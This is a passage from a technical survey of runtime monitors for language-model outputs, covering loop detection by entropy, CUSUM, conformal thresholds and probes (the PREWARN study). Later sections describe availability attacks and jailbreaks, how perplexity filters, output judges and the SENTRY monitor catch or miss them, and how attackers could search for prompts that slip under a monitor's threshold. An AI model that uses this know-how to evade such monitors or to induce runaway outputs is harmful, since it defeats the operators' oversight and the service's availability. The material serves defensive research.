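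With a threshold of 20, the theorem guarantees only an average of at least 20 tokens before a false alarm. False alarms may be much rarer in practice, since typical healthy scores lie well below the baseline.

A token cap makes a stronger guarantee possible. Stop the process at the alarm or at the cap $N$, whichever comes first. The stopping time is then at most $N$, and the argument used for Ville's inequality gives

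$$\Pr(\text{false alarm by token } N) \le \frac{N}{c}$$

For a cap of 4,096 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 5%, $c$ must be 4,096/0.05 = 81,920. CUSUM would reach that value after 84 tokens of looping. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic would reach it after 63 because it adds up the winnings of all the gamblers.

Shin and colleagues also describe a version that needs no cap, in which the gamblers' starting amounts add up to at most one unit. This restores the bound on the probability of any false alarm, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the token position at which the loop begins. If the gambler who starts at token $j$ receives $1/(j(j+1))$, and one gambler must reach 20 to trigger the alarm, the loop in the example triggers it after 125 tokens.

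| Monitor | Delay for a loop starting at token 1,001 | Guarantee if the null hypothesis holds |
|---|---|---|
| One product, threshold 20 | 719 tokens | At most 5% of healthy outputs raise an alarm, at any length |
| CUSUM, threshold 20 | 23 tokens | At least 20 tokens on average before a false alarm |
| CUSUM, threshold 81,920 | 84 tokens | At most 5% of healthy outputs raise an alarm within 4,096 tokens |
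| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 81,920 | 63 tokens | At most 5% of healthy outputs raise an alarm within 4,096 tokens |
| Weighted starts, threshold 20 | 125 tokens | At most 5% of healthy outputs raise an alarm, at any length |

A bound on false alarms is worth waiting 40 to 100 tokens longer than plain CUSUM when a loop would otherwise run for thousands of tokens. A lower threshold may be possible. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a single e-process can use a threshold below $1/\alpha$ if the maximum length is fixed in advance.

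### False alarms per token and per output

Research on change detection usually states the false-alarm rate as an average number of tokens between alarms, which can make a detector look much better than its false-alarm rate per output does. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared detectors on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Each detector was set to average 100 healthy tokens between false alarms. The outputs were about 120 tokens long, so if false alarms came independently, about 70% of healthy outputs would raise at least one.

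Reported delays can similarly mislead when they leave out missed hallucinations. The fastest detector caught hallucinations 11 to 13 tokens after they began, but every detector missed more than two thirds of all hallucinations, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Loops may well be easier to detect, since they change the score more and last longer.

### A nominal 5% and a measured 20%

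How well the alarm works depends heavily on the baseline $\mu_0$, as Ettifouri and colleagues' first run shows. They set $\mu_0$ to 0.15, below the average healthy score of 0.23, so the gambler tended to win on healthy text. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a constant score of 0.23, the alarm would go off after 77 tokens. In the experiment, it went off on 93–95% of all outputs, and an output with an alarm was no more likely to be failing than any other.

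Each of these alarms made the decoder delete the latest tokens and try again. Ettifouri and colleagues blame such indiscriminate corrections for spoiling four correct answers from the compressed model and seven from the uncompressed one.

They then raised $\mu_0$ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of token scores in correct, finished outputs from the uncompressed model. They applied the new baseline to outputs generated without intervention, 38% of which were failing. Precision in the table is the share of alarms raised on failing outputs.

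| Model | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 57% | 56% |
| Compressed to 4 bits | 61% | 46% |

Recalibration made the alarm informative, though still weak. At these rates, 100 outputs from the compressed model would trigger about 29 alarms, 11 of them false. The failures were mostly wrong or unfinished answers, and hardly any were severe loops, so the detection rates give little evidence of how well the monitor detects loops.

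The measured false-alarm rate was about 20%, four times the nominal 5%. One likely reason is the CUSUM reset, because the 5% applies only to the product without resets. The other is that a percentile taken over all tokens does not establish the null hypothesis.

That hypothesis is about the average score at each token given everything before it, and high scores come in runs. Suppose one healthy token in ten scores 0.6 and the rest score 0.19, for an average of 0.23. The percentile is the same whatever order these scores come in, but the order affects CUSUM. If the high scores are scattered, CUSUM returns to zero after each one. If 100 of them come in a row, perhaps in a long stretch of repetitive algebra, it reaches log 20 after 34 tokens.

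A higher baseline would cover more of these runs, but the alarm would catch loops later or miss them. The harmless search with the changing number scored 0.50 on average, so it would trigger an alarm after about 70 tokens under the baseline of 0.41. A baseline of 0.50 would avoid that alarm but lengthen the delay on a loop from 23 to 32 tokens. With a baseline of 0.70, a loop that scores 0.7 would never trigger the alarm.

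The 20% may also be optimistic because Ettifouri and colleagues did not strictly separate calibration outputs from evaluation outputs. They identify e-detectors as the formal fix but have not built one. An e-detector would remove the error caused by the reset, but it would still need a baseline that holds at every token. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a monitor for language models should look for changes in how each observation depends on the past.

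A builder can avoid the null hypothesis by calibrating the threshold on whole outputs. The method of Sadhuka and colleagues works for any score computed as the output grows, including a CUSUM value. The builder records the highest CUSUM value in each of 99 healthy outputs and uses the 95th smallest of these as the threshold. This keeps CUSUM's short delay and bounds the average false-alarm rate at 5%, even if the baseline is wrong and the tokens are strongly dependent. A poor baseline reduces detection but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

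### A single threshold compared with sequential tests

If a threshold is calibrated on whole outputs, accumulating evidence may not be worth the effort. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single fixed threshold with e-valuator, a sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues that accumulates evidence across steps. Both methods used scores from a verifier, a separate model that judged the output after each step. The experiment covered incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and harmful replies, but not runaway outputs.

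E-valuator learns how much more likely a history of scores is in failing outputs than in healthy ones, and it raises an alarm when this ratio grows large. The simpler monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues set that threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control bounds the average false-alarm rate. If $\hat{R}$ is the share of the $n$ healthy calibration outputs that raise an alarm, the threshold must satisfy

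$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 outputs and a 5% limit, this allows at most four alarms, the same as the 95th-score rule. The stricter version requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to stay below the limit. Both versions count an error whenever a healthy output triggers an alarm at any step.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article on the work, gives figures for conformal risk control with a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last column shows how much of the output had passed, on average, when the alarm went off.

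| Outputs | Failures detected, single threshold / e-valuator | Point of alarm, single threshold / e-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80% / 80% | 35% / 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% / 76% | 40% / 49% |
| Harmful replies, FineHarm | 99.5% / 99.5% | 14% / 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% / 54% | 26% / 55% |

The single threshold did about as well in three of the four tests and clearly worse on the red-teaming conversations. It often raised the alarm earlier, but the times in the last column include only detected failures. On the red-teaming conversations it detected far fewer failures, possibly the more obvious ones, so the two methods' times for that test are not directly comparable.

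The single threshold kept its false-alarm rate within the limit in these experiments. The version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral outputs. The inequality would apply if the ratio were known exactly, but e-valuator has to estimate it from data. The version that sets its threshold from the highest values of healthy outputs stayed within its limits.

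Sadhuka and colleagues judged single thresholds less favourably. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their sequential test, E-valuator, detected 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A single threshold detected 36% with a rate of 12%, less than a third of the rate allowed. The verifier in that test wrote out its probabilities as text, and such scores may take only a few distinct values. If many healthy outputs share the same score, the threshold must flag all of them or none. That may explain part of the gap, though E-valuator was also faster on mathematics problems, where the scores were continuous.

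The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of test. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's score with the lowest token log-probability in each step of the Mistral solutions. With a false-alarm limit near 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%. A measure based on the whole next-token distribution did no better. The log-probability version would also miss a loop in which the model assigns high probability to each repeated token.

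A conformal threshold on a well-chosen score is therefore a sensible start for a monitor of runaway outputs. A CUSUM value calibrated on whole outputs is worth adding if it detects more failures on separate test data.

### Errors outside the guarantee

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms. To limit missed failures, the builder has to calibrate on failing outputs instead. For example, a builder with 99 labelled loops can record the highest score in each and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these. An alarm that goes off when the score reaches this threshold misses at most 5% of similar loops on average. When Schirmer and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on mathematics problems, the share of missed failures stayed within its limit, but low limits led to high false-alarm rates.

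One threshold can fix only one of the two error rates, false alarms or misses, in advance. The other then depends on how well the signal separates healthy outputs from failing ones. Fixing the miss rate requires a sample of loops, and suitable ones may be hard to collect, since loops from a benchmark designed to provoke them are not exchangeable with those that occur in ordinary use. Calibrating for either rate does not bound the delay, because an alarm on the last token before the length cap still counts as a detection.

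A change in the model, the decoding temperature or the mix of prompts can break exchangeability, and the false-alarm rate may then rise or fall. A higher token cap can also break exchangeability because it gives healthy outputs more time to reach a high score. The builder should collect new healthy outputs after any such change.

Attackers can search beyond the calibration data for prompts whose outputs run on while the score stays below the threshold. A bound on false alarms among healthy outputs does not limit how many such prompts they find.

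## Testing whether alarms come in time

A calibrated threshold limits how often healthy outputs raise an alarm, but it does not control when the alarm goes off in a failing output. A builder who wants to prevent a loop needs a warning before it starts, while an alarm a few hundred tokens into the loop may be enough to save hardware time. De Negri and colleagues designed PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation), a test protocol that measures both kinds of alarm, and applied it to loops in three open models.

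### How PREWARN works

De Negri and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and a cap of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. They used 1,701 prompts for training, 364 for validation and 365 for testing. The other 1,200 came from two sources absent from training and validation, and served as a second test set.

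Only an output that reaches the cap can count as a loop in this study. Claude Sonnet 5 read each capped output and quoted the words where the loop began, which gave the onset. Human reviewers then checked every capped output in the test sets. Where they agreed that an output was a loop, they kept Claude's onset in 74% of cases for Apertus, 92% for Llama and 87% for Mistral. On Apertus, Claude had placed ten onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. When an onset is placed too late, an alarm raised after the loop began can look like an early warning.

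The protocol itself has three steps:

1. Set the threshold to the lowest value at which no more than 5% of healthy validation outputs raise an alarm. This is close to the conformal threshold, without its small correction for sample size.
2. Run the monitor over every test output with that threshold, and record which tokens it flags and where the first alarm falls.
3. Compare the alarms with the onset. The main results are the detection rate, the early-warning rate and the median distance from the onset to the first alarm. Another measure, warning coverage, is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags.

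Some alarms will come before the onset by chance. De Negri and colleagues therefore include a monitor that flags each token at random, with a probability that gives the same 5% false-alarm rate.

### A high AUROC without a warning

AUROC does not measure when an alarm comes. De Negri and colleagues compute it by giving each output the highest score of any of its tokens, regardless of that token's position.

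The token-cap rule, which goes off only at the last token of a capped output, gives that token a score of 1 and every other token 0. It never warns, yet its AUROC is 0.9990 on Apertus, 0.9988 on Llama and 0.9995 on Mistral. Every loop reaches the cap and scores 1, while nearly all healthy outputs score 0. If a share $f$ of healthy outputs also reach the cap, they tie with the loops, and a tie counts as half:

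$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-f) + \frac{f}{2} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

With $f$ at 0.2%, this gives 0.999.

Even random scores can distinguish loops from healthy outputs well, because loops are longer. Suppose each token in a 4,096-token loop and a 500-token healthy output receives an independent random score. The highest of the 4,596 scores is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the loop with probability 4,096/4,596 ≈ 0.89. The random alarms in the experiment had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.90.

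De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of a trained probe on Apertus, with the false-alarm limit at 1%. With the original scores, 43% of first alarms came before the onset. Shuffling the scores within each output raised this share to 96%, and keeping only the highest score in each output lowered it to 2%. The AUROC was 0.9991 in all three cases.

AUROC is therefore a poor way to choose between monitors when timing matters. Across 27 ways of training a probe, the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on test data (rank correlation 0.33, where 1 means identical order). Ranking by warning coverage on validation data instead gave a correlation of 0.94.

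Accuracy is also a poor measure of a monitor. On Apertus, 3.2% of test outputs looped, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 96.8% of the time.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a good detection rate at a strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a monitor for high-stakes requests that had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of these requests at a false-alarm limit of 5%. This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of outputs, while the threshold depends on the few healthy outputs with the highest scores.

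### Low entropy against repetition rules and probes

Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, the early-warning rate and the median position of the first alarm, in tokens relative to the onset. A negative position means the alarm came before the onset. The false-alarm limit is 5%. The frozen probe reads the unchanged model's activations, while the adapted probe is trained together with small additions to the layers below it.

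| Monitor | Apertus (116 loops) | Llama (284 loops) | Mistral (315 loops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 100% / 11% / +536 | 84% / 12% / +964 | 97% / 8% / +496 |
| Low surprisal | 100% / 13% / +400 | 94% / 10% / +945 | 98% / 5% / +347 |
| Repeated n-grams | 99% / 14% / +187 | 81% / 30% / +156 | 91% / 7% / +156 |
| Seq-rep-n | 93% / 30% / +148 | 99% / 36% / +231 | 100% / 20% / +192 |
| Rep/ℓ | 100% / 27% / +230 | 100% / 36% / +262 | 100% / 20% / +301 |
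| Frozen probe | 100% / 66% / −172 | 100% / 59% / −137 | 99% / 26% / +108 |
| Adapted probe | 100% / 70% / −214 | 100% / 66% / −236 | 99% / 31% / +76 |
| Token-cap rule | 100% / 0% / +3,276 | 100% / 0% / +2,958 | 100% / 0% / +3,688 |
| Random alarms | 32% / 25% / +985 | 29% / 34% / +632 | 35% / 17% / +1,254 |

The low-entropy alarm detects most loops, but it detects them late. Its delay has two parts.

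The first cycle of a loop is new text, so a repetition measure has nothing to match it with. When a model first writes "Let me check this again", it may also be no more certain of that sentence than of any other. Repetition and higher confidence appear only in the second cycle, although the base models in Mahaut and Franzon's greedy experiment were confident from the first.

The averaging window then adds to the delay. De Negri and colleagues tuned the entropy window to 512 tokens for Apertus and Mistral and 256 for Llama. With the entropies and threshold from the earlier windowed example, the alarm goes off after 131 repeated tokens for a 256-token window and after 261 for a 512-token window. If the cycle is 40 tokens long, the alarms would come 170 and 300 tokens after the onset. The measured delays are longer, perhaps because real cycles are longer or because entropy falls gradually over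 several cycles.

Different tuning might shorten this delay. De Negri and colleagues chose the window that flagged the largest share of tokens just before the onset. At the 1% limit, the entropy alarm flagged less than 2% of those tokens with every window, so the choice had little to do with detection speed.

A late alarm can still save most of the wasted computation. The token-cap rule goes off at token 4,096, so its row shows how many tokens usually remain after a loop starts, which is 3,276 on Apertus. If a loop starts at the median position and the low-entropy alarm comes after the median delay, stopping at the alarm saves 2,740 of those tokens, or 84%. The same calculation gives 67% on Llama and 87% on Mistral, but the alarm misses 16% of loops on Llama.

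As a warning, the low-entropy alarm is no better than chance. Its early-warning rate is below that of random alarms on all three models. Because random alarms miss most loops, a second comparison uses the share of all loops that each monitor flags before the onset, which is the detection rate times the early-warning rate. On Apertus, Llama and Mistral, this share is 11%, 10% and 7% for the low-entropy alarm and 8%, 10% and 6% for random alarms.

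The repetition rules look better on this measure. Seq-rep-n flags 28%, 35% and 20% of all loops before onset, well above chance. De Negri and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the early-warning rates that no untrained rule warns much more often than random alarms. They attribute the early flags to outputs that were repetitive from the start. Such outputs may be more likely to end in a loop, which would make the flags useful even if the rule cannot predict when the loop will begin.

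Only the probes warn before most of the loops they flag, and they do so only on Apertus and Llama. On those two models, the frozen probe flags tokens more often as the loop approaches. On Mistral, it flags tokens at about the same rate until the loop begins, so it detects loops there but doesn't predict them. Adapting the layers more than doubles warning coverage on every model but raises the early-warning rate by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Many of the extra flags fall in outputs where the frozen probe had already raised an alarm before the loop began.

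A stricter false-alarm limit makes every alarm later. The three figures in each cell below are for Apertus, Llama and Mistral.

| False-alarm limit | Low entropy: detection rate | Low entropy: median delay in tokens | Frozen probe: early-warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% / 19% / 95% | 927 / 1,316 / 665 | 43% / 18% / 8% |
| 5% | 100% / 84% / 97% | 536 / 964 / 496 | 66% / 59% / 26% |
| 10% | 100% / 99% / 99% | 516 / 632 / 425 | 75% / 72% / 38% |

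At 1%, the low-entropy alarm misses four in five loops on Llama, and neither kind of probe warns before most loops on any model. De Negri and colleagues also tried requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm, recalibrating the threshold each time. This filtered out isolated flags and allowed a lower threshold, but the first alarm did not come earlier.

### Effects of the onset and of output length

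These results depend on placing the onset at the first token of the first cycle. On the unfamiliar prompts, the frozen probe for Apertus had an early-warning rate of 58% with the labelling model's onsets and 46% after human correction, though that test included only about two dozen loops. Only one reviewer read each output, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree on an onset.

The test counts an output as healthy if it loops for a while and then ends. The reported false-alarm rates may therefore be overstated for a builder who would want to stop such outputs. The test also doesn't count catching them as a success.

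The study also did not test the probes separately on prompts that ask for repetition. The false-alarm rate could be much higher on a service whose users often request long lists or repeated templates than on the study's mix of prompts.

Length is a more serious problem for the early warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy output would have ended. Suppose every healthy output ends by token 600 and every loop begins at token 1,000. An alarm that always goes off at token 700 would then warn of every loop and never raise a false alarm, even though it uses only the length. A monitor that partly tracks length gets better results for the same reason.

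A test could remove this effect by comparing outputs that are about to loop with healthy outputs still running at the same token. De Negri and colleagues partly do this by plotting flags by position. On Apertus, the adapted probes flagged failing outputs at a higher rate long before onset than they flagged healthy outputs at any of the first 2,048 positions, so they probably detect something besides length. On Llama, healthy outputs reached the same rate once they were long enough. The study does not test an alarm that fires at a set length below the cap, which would have shown how many of the warnings a simple token counter could match.

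### Predicting loops in reasoning models

Duan and colleagues report much longer warning times than PREWARN does. They tested eight reasoning models on LoopBench, their set of loop-provoking problems, and tried to predict only statement loops. A linear classifier scores each sentence from its average activations in the last layer, and a CUSUM adds up how far these scores lie above the average for outputs that do not loop. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model. It came before the repetition in 64–76% of looping outputs, by an average of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, but it also went off on 24–34% of outputs that did not loop. When one sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger the alarm, this false-positive rate rose to 40–62%.

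These false-positive rates are surprisingly high given the calibration. Duan and colleagues took 50 normal outputs per model and set the threshold at or above the highest sum among them. By the rank argument for conformal thresholds, only about one similar output in 51 should exceed the highest of 50. The calibration outputs may have differed from the test outputs.

The 64–76% is not directly comparable to PREWARN's early-warning rates. Duan and colleagues divide by all looping outputs, not only those that raised an alarm, and they count from the start of the repetition instead of the first token of the first cycle. Reasoning models often return to the same idea before they repeat its wording, so an alarm long before the repetition may still come after the problem has begun. Duan and colleagues' test sets also had about as many loops as normal outputs.

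In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) asked whether the first few hundred tokens reveal that a model will never finish reasoning. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In their first run, 43.5% of outputs reached the limit before the reasoning finished. Of these, 11.5% were correct, compared with 96.5% of the outputs that finished.

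They then repeated the run and trained probes on activations at nine positions between tokens 50 and 300. At token 150, the best probe from any layer had an AUROC of 0.61. A baseline that used entropy, repeated word sequences and the token count scored between 0.53 and 0.60, so early entropy hardly helped predict which outputs would run on. The activation probe did better than the baseline at eight of the nine positions, but by an average of only 0.035, which could be chance (p = 0.063).

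The probe's true AUROC may be lower than 0.61. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so 0.45 became 0.55. If they did this in each of their five test groups of 40 outputs, a probe with no predictive power would average about 0.58. They also picked the best of 28 layers, which may have raised the score further. They describe the accuracy as too low for practical use.

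| | De Negri and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Oladri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Repetition that lasts to the cap | Repeated statements | Reasoning unfinished at 10,000 tokens |
| Models | Three instruction-tuned models | Eight reasoning models | One reasoning model |
| Decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Greedy | Greedy |
| Failing share of the main test | 3–9% | About half | 38% |
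| Threshold | Fixed in advance for 5% false alarms | Tuned for each model | None, AUROC only |
| Start of the failure | First token of the first cycle | Start of the repetition | Not marked |

Greedy decoding makes loops more common, so results from the two studies of reasoning models may not carry over to models that sample. No study in the table measured early warnings at a fixed, low false-alarm rate for reasoning models that sample.

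Some studies measure lead time from the end of a run instead of the start of the failure. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, trained to flag a run when failure lies within a chosen horizon. A wider horizon gives earlier alarms but catches fewer failures. De Negri and colleagues point out that PrefixGuard's lead times count back from the end of the run. By that measure, an alarm 536 tokens into a loop that starts at token 820 would have a lead of 2,740 tokens under the 4,096-token cap, although it gives no advance warning of the loop.

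### How many alarms are true

Loops are rare, so even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than true ones. If a share $\pi$ of outputs fail, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The main test for Apertus had about 3,650 outputs, of which 116 (3.2%) looped. A monitor that detected all of them and raised false alarms on 5% of the rest would produce 116 true alarms and 177 false ones, so 40% of its alarms would be true. On the unfamiliar prompts, 24 of about 12,000 outputs looped (0.2%). The same monitor would raise about 599 false alarms there, and only 4% of its alarms would be true.

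A balanced test set hides how often alarms would be false when loops are rare. Duan and colleagues' detector for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a false-positive rate of 24%. If 3.2% of outputs looped, at most 12% of its alarms would be correct, even if it eventually flagged every loop.

The measured false-alarm rates on the unfamiliar prompts were mostly well below 5%, which makes the results more favorable. The table uses the thresholds set on the original validation data.

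| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that loop | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Low entropy: false-alarm rate | 1.2% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Low entropy: share of alarms that are true | 14% | 29% | 15% |
| Seq-rep-n: false-alarm rate | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Seq-rep-n: share of alarms that are true | 24% | 68% | 58% |
| Frozen probe: false-alarm rate | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Frozen probe: share of alarms that are true | 40% | 79% | 78% |

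Most low-entropy alarms were false on all three models. Counting repeated text did considerably better, without access to the model's internals. Shorter outputs explain only part of the fall in false alarms. The false-alarm rate of random alarms depends on length alone, and it fell only from about 5% to about 4%.

The probes also gave early warning much less often on these prompts. The frozen probe's early-warning rate fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The adapted probes did better, and on Apertus they warned before almost all of the 24 loops.

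Changing the prompts can also raise the false-alarm rate, as it did for the low-entropy alarm on Mistral. In a test of monitors for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19–20%. The builder therefore has to measure the failure rate and the false-alarm rate on the outputs the monitor will watch.

The false-alarm rate per output can also understate how often false alarms interrupt an agent's users. If an agent writes ten outputs to complete a task, and each healthy output has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will interrupt about 40% of healthy tasks at least once.

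## Outputs induced by an attacker

The loops in those tests began by accident. An attacker can cause runaway outputs on purpose, or get a model to write text it would normally refuse to write. Some of these attacks can raise the model's confidence and others can lower it, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can look for prompts that it misses.

### Long outputs and forbidden content

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce forbidden content, while an availability attack makes a service slow or unusable. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) contrasts availability attacks on models with ordinary denial of service, which usually floods a server with requests. One request of normal size can make a model generate thousands of tokens, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop the attack. The final answer can still be correct, in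 which case a monitor that checks only answer quality will miss the attack.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the long outputs into two kinds. In overthinking, the model stays on task and can still end normally, but it writes far more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the text no longer follows the task and often falls into a loop.

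| Attacker's aim | Likely trace in the output's confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Raised surprisal in the first tokens | Measured on eight models, absent on two |
| Long output through a loop | Entropy close to zero once the loop is established | Inferred from accidental loops |
| Long output that stays on the task | Probably similar to healthy text | Untested |

The second row rests on self-reinforcement, the growth in confidence with each repeat, which should not depend on who started the loop.

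The attacker may be someone other than the person who sends the request. Gu and colleagues list retrieved documents, poisoned training data and altered model weights among the ways an attack can reach a model. Someone who asks for a summary of a malicious web page could unknowingly set off a runaway output.

### Reading the prompt and reading the output

A monitor that reads the prompt can act before the model generates anything. Such monitors usually compute the prompt's perplexity and reject the prompt if it is high. Zhang and colleagues measured prompt perplexity for three availability attacks in their paper introducing PD3F, a defence for shared services.

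| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Attack with an optimised string of tokens | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| Attack through poisoned training data | 249 | 287 | 197 |
| Attack in fluent text | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

A filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts would catch the first two attacks but miss the fluent one, whose prompts are more predictable than ordinary requests. Also rejecting prompts with very low perplexity might catch it, but might block harmless prompts full of standard wording.

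Zhang and colleagues also tested defences in which a model judges whether a text looks like an attack. When the model judged the prompt, it caught all the fluent and optimised attacks but none of the attacks through poisoned training data, whose prompts may contain nothing suspicious. When it judged the output, it caught all the optimised and poisoning attacks but only 20%, 0% and 50% of the fluent ones on the three models. A service could therefore benefit from both checks, though the output check can act only after the model has produced some output.

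### Raised surprisal after jailbreak prompts

The strongest evidence for an uncertainty monitor against attackers comes from Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. Their monitor, SENTRY, reads only the first ten tokens of the output, which the model generates greedily. It computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i\, s_i$$

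where $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$ and $r_i$ is its relevance. To find the relevance, SENTRY removes the token and measures how much the meaning of its sentence changes. The ten weights sum to one, so the score is a weighted average surprisal in nats.

Rubenbauer and colleagues gave each of eight open models 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks, which combined the harmful requests with text meant to get past the model's safety training. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the prompts in each group. For precision and the detection rate, a failing output is one that answered a harmful request.

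| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 76% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 62% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 53% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 82% | 68% |
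| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 70% | 33% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | – | – |

On six models, jailbreak outputs scored about three to eight times as high as harmless ones. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests with confidence and leaves it uncertain when a jailbreak makes it answer. That would explain the poor result on Vicuna, which has little safety training and answered most of the plainly harmful prompts. No jailbreak succeeded on Falcon3, so its low scores come from refusals and provide little evidence about detection.

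The monitor detected nearly all successful jailbreaks on the four Llama models, but at a high false-alarm rate. Its threshold is the third quartile of the scores for a set of harmless prompts, so a quarter of those prompts score above it. The precision and detection rates imply that the monitor flagged about 14% to 40% of the outputs that did not answer a harmful request. If 1% of a service's requests were jailbreaks, and the monitor detected 98% of them while flagging 25% of the other requests, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

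The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts the builder collects. For Llama 3 8B, the 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. On a set of 2,000 prompts, the middle half of the outputs without a refusal averaged 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag about half of all the outputs without a refusal.

A second test used 200 prompts of each kind. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the Llama and Mistral models, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. Llama Guard 3 1B, a model trained to recognise harmful text, scored lower on every model. But it too received only ten output tokens, and Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more text to work well.

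The jailbreaks also had little variety, since the 50 prompts for each model used the same added text and differed only in the harmful request. On the DeepSeek model, the first and third quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, which suggests that many of the outputs began with the same words. The monitor may be responding to the unusual format of these prompts rather than their harmful content. Adding the same text to harmless requests would test this.

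### Opposite thresholds for jailbreaks and loops

A high-uncertainty alarm set at 0.21 cannot detect an established loop in which each token has a surprisal of 0.001. The loop would score about as low as the most confident refusals. SENTRY would also miss the loop because it uses only the first ten tokens.

A low-uncertainty alarm on the same ten-token score would go off on many correct refusals. Llama 2's refusals of plainly harmful prompts averaged only 0.01, because the model uses a standard phrase. A window of several hundred tokens largely avoids this problem, because refusals are usually much shorter. A monitor for both attacks therefore needs a high-uncertainty alarm on the opening of the output and a separate low-uncertainty alarm over a long window. Neither alarm is likely to catch a long output that stays on the task.

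### End-token scores under attack and the PD3F defence

In the PD3F paper, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the end token's logit during attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Under all three attacks, this logit stayed low and varied little for the full 4,096 tokens, while the largest logit stayed high.

This pattern is a plausible warning sign, but the plots do not establish that it would make a usable alarm. They show only attacks, and the end token is also improbable in much normal text. A high top logit does not by itself imply high confidence.

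PD3F uses the end-token logit to shorten outputs instead of raising an alarm. It keeps a reputation score $S_u$ for each user, which falls after requests with unusual running time, memory use or length. The score sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next output:

$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

Here $S_0$ is a new user's score, $L_{\max}$ is the token cap and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average output length. With a cap of 4,096 and an average length of 400, a user whose score has fallen by half has a soft limit of 2,448 tokens.

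Once the output passes this limit, PD3F replaces the end token's logit $z$ with

$$z' = \Big(\eta d - \frac{d}{n - L_u}\Big)\,(z + \gamma c)$$

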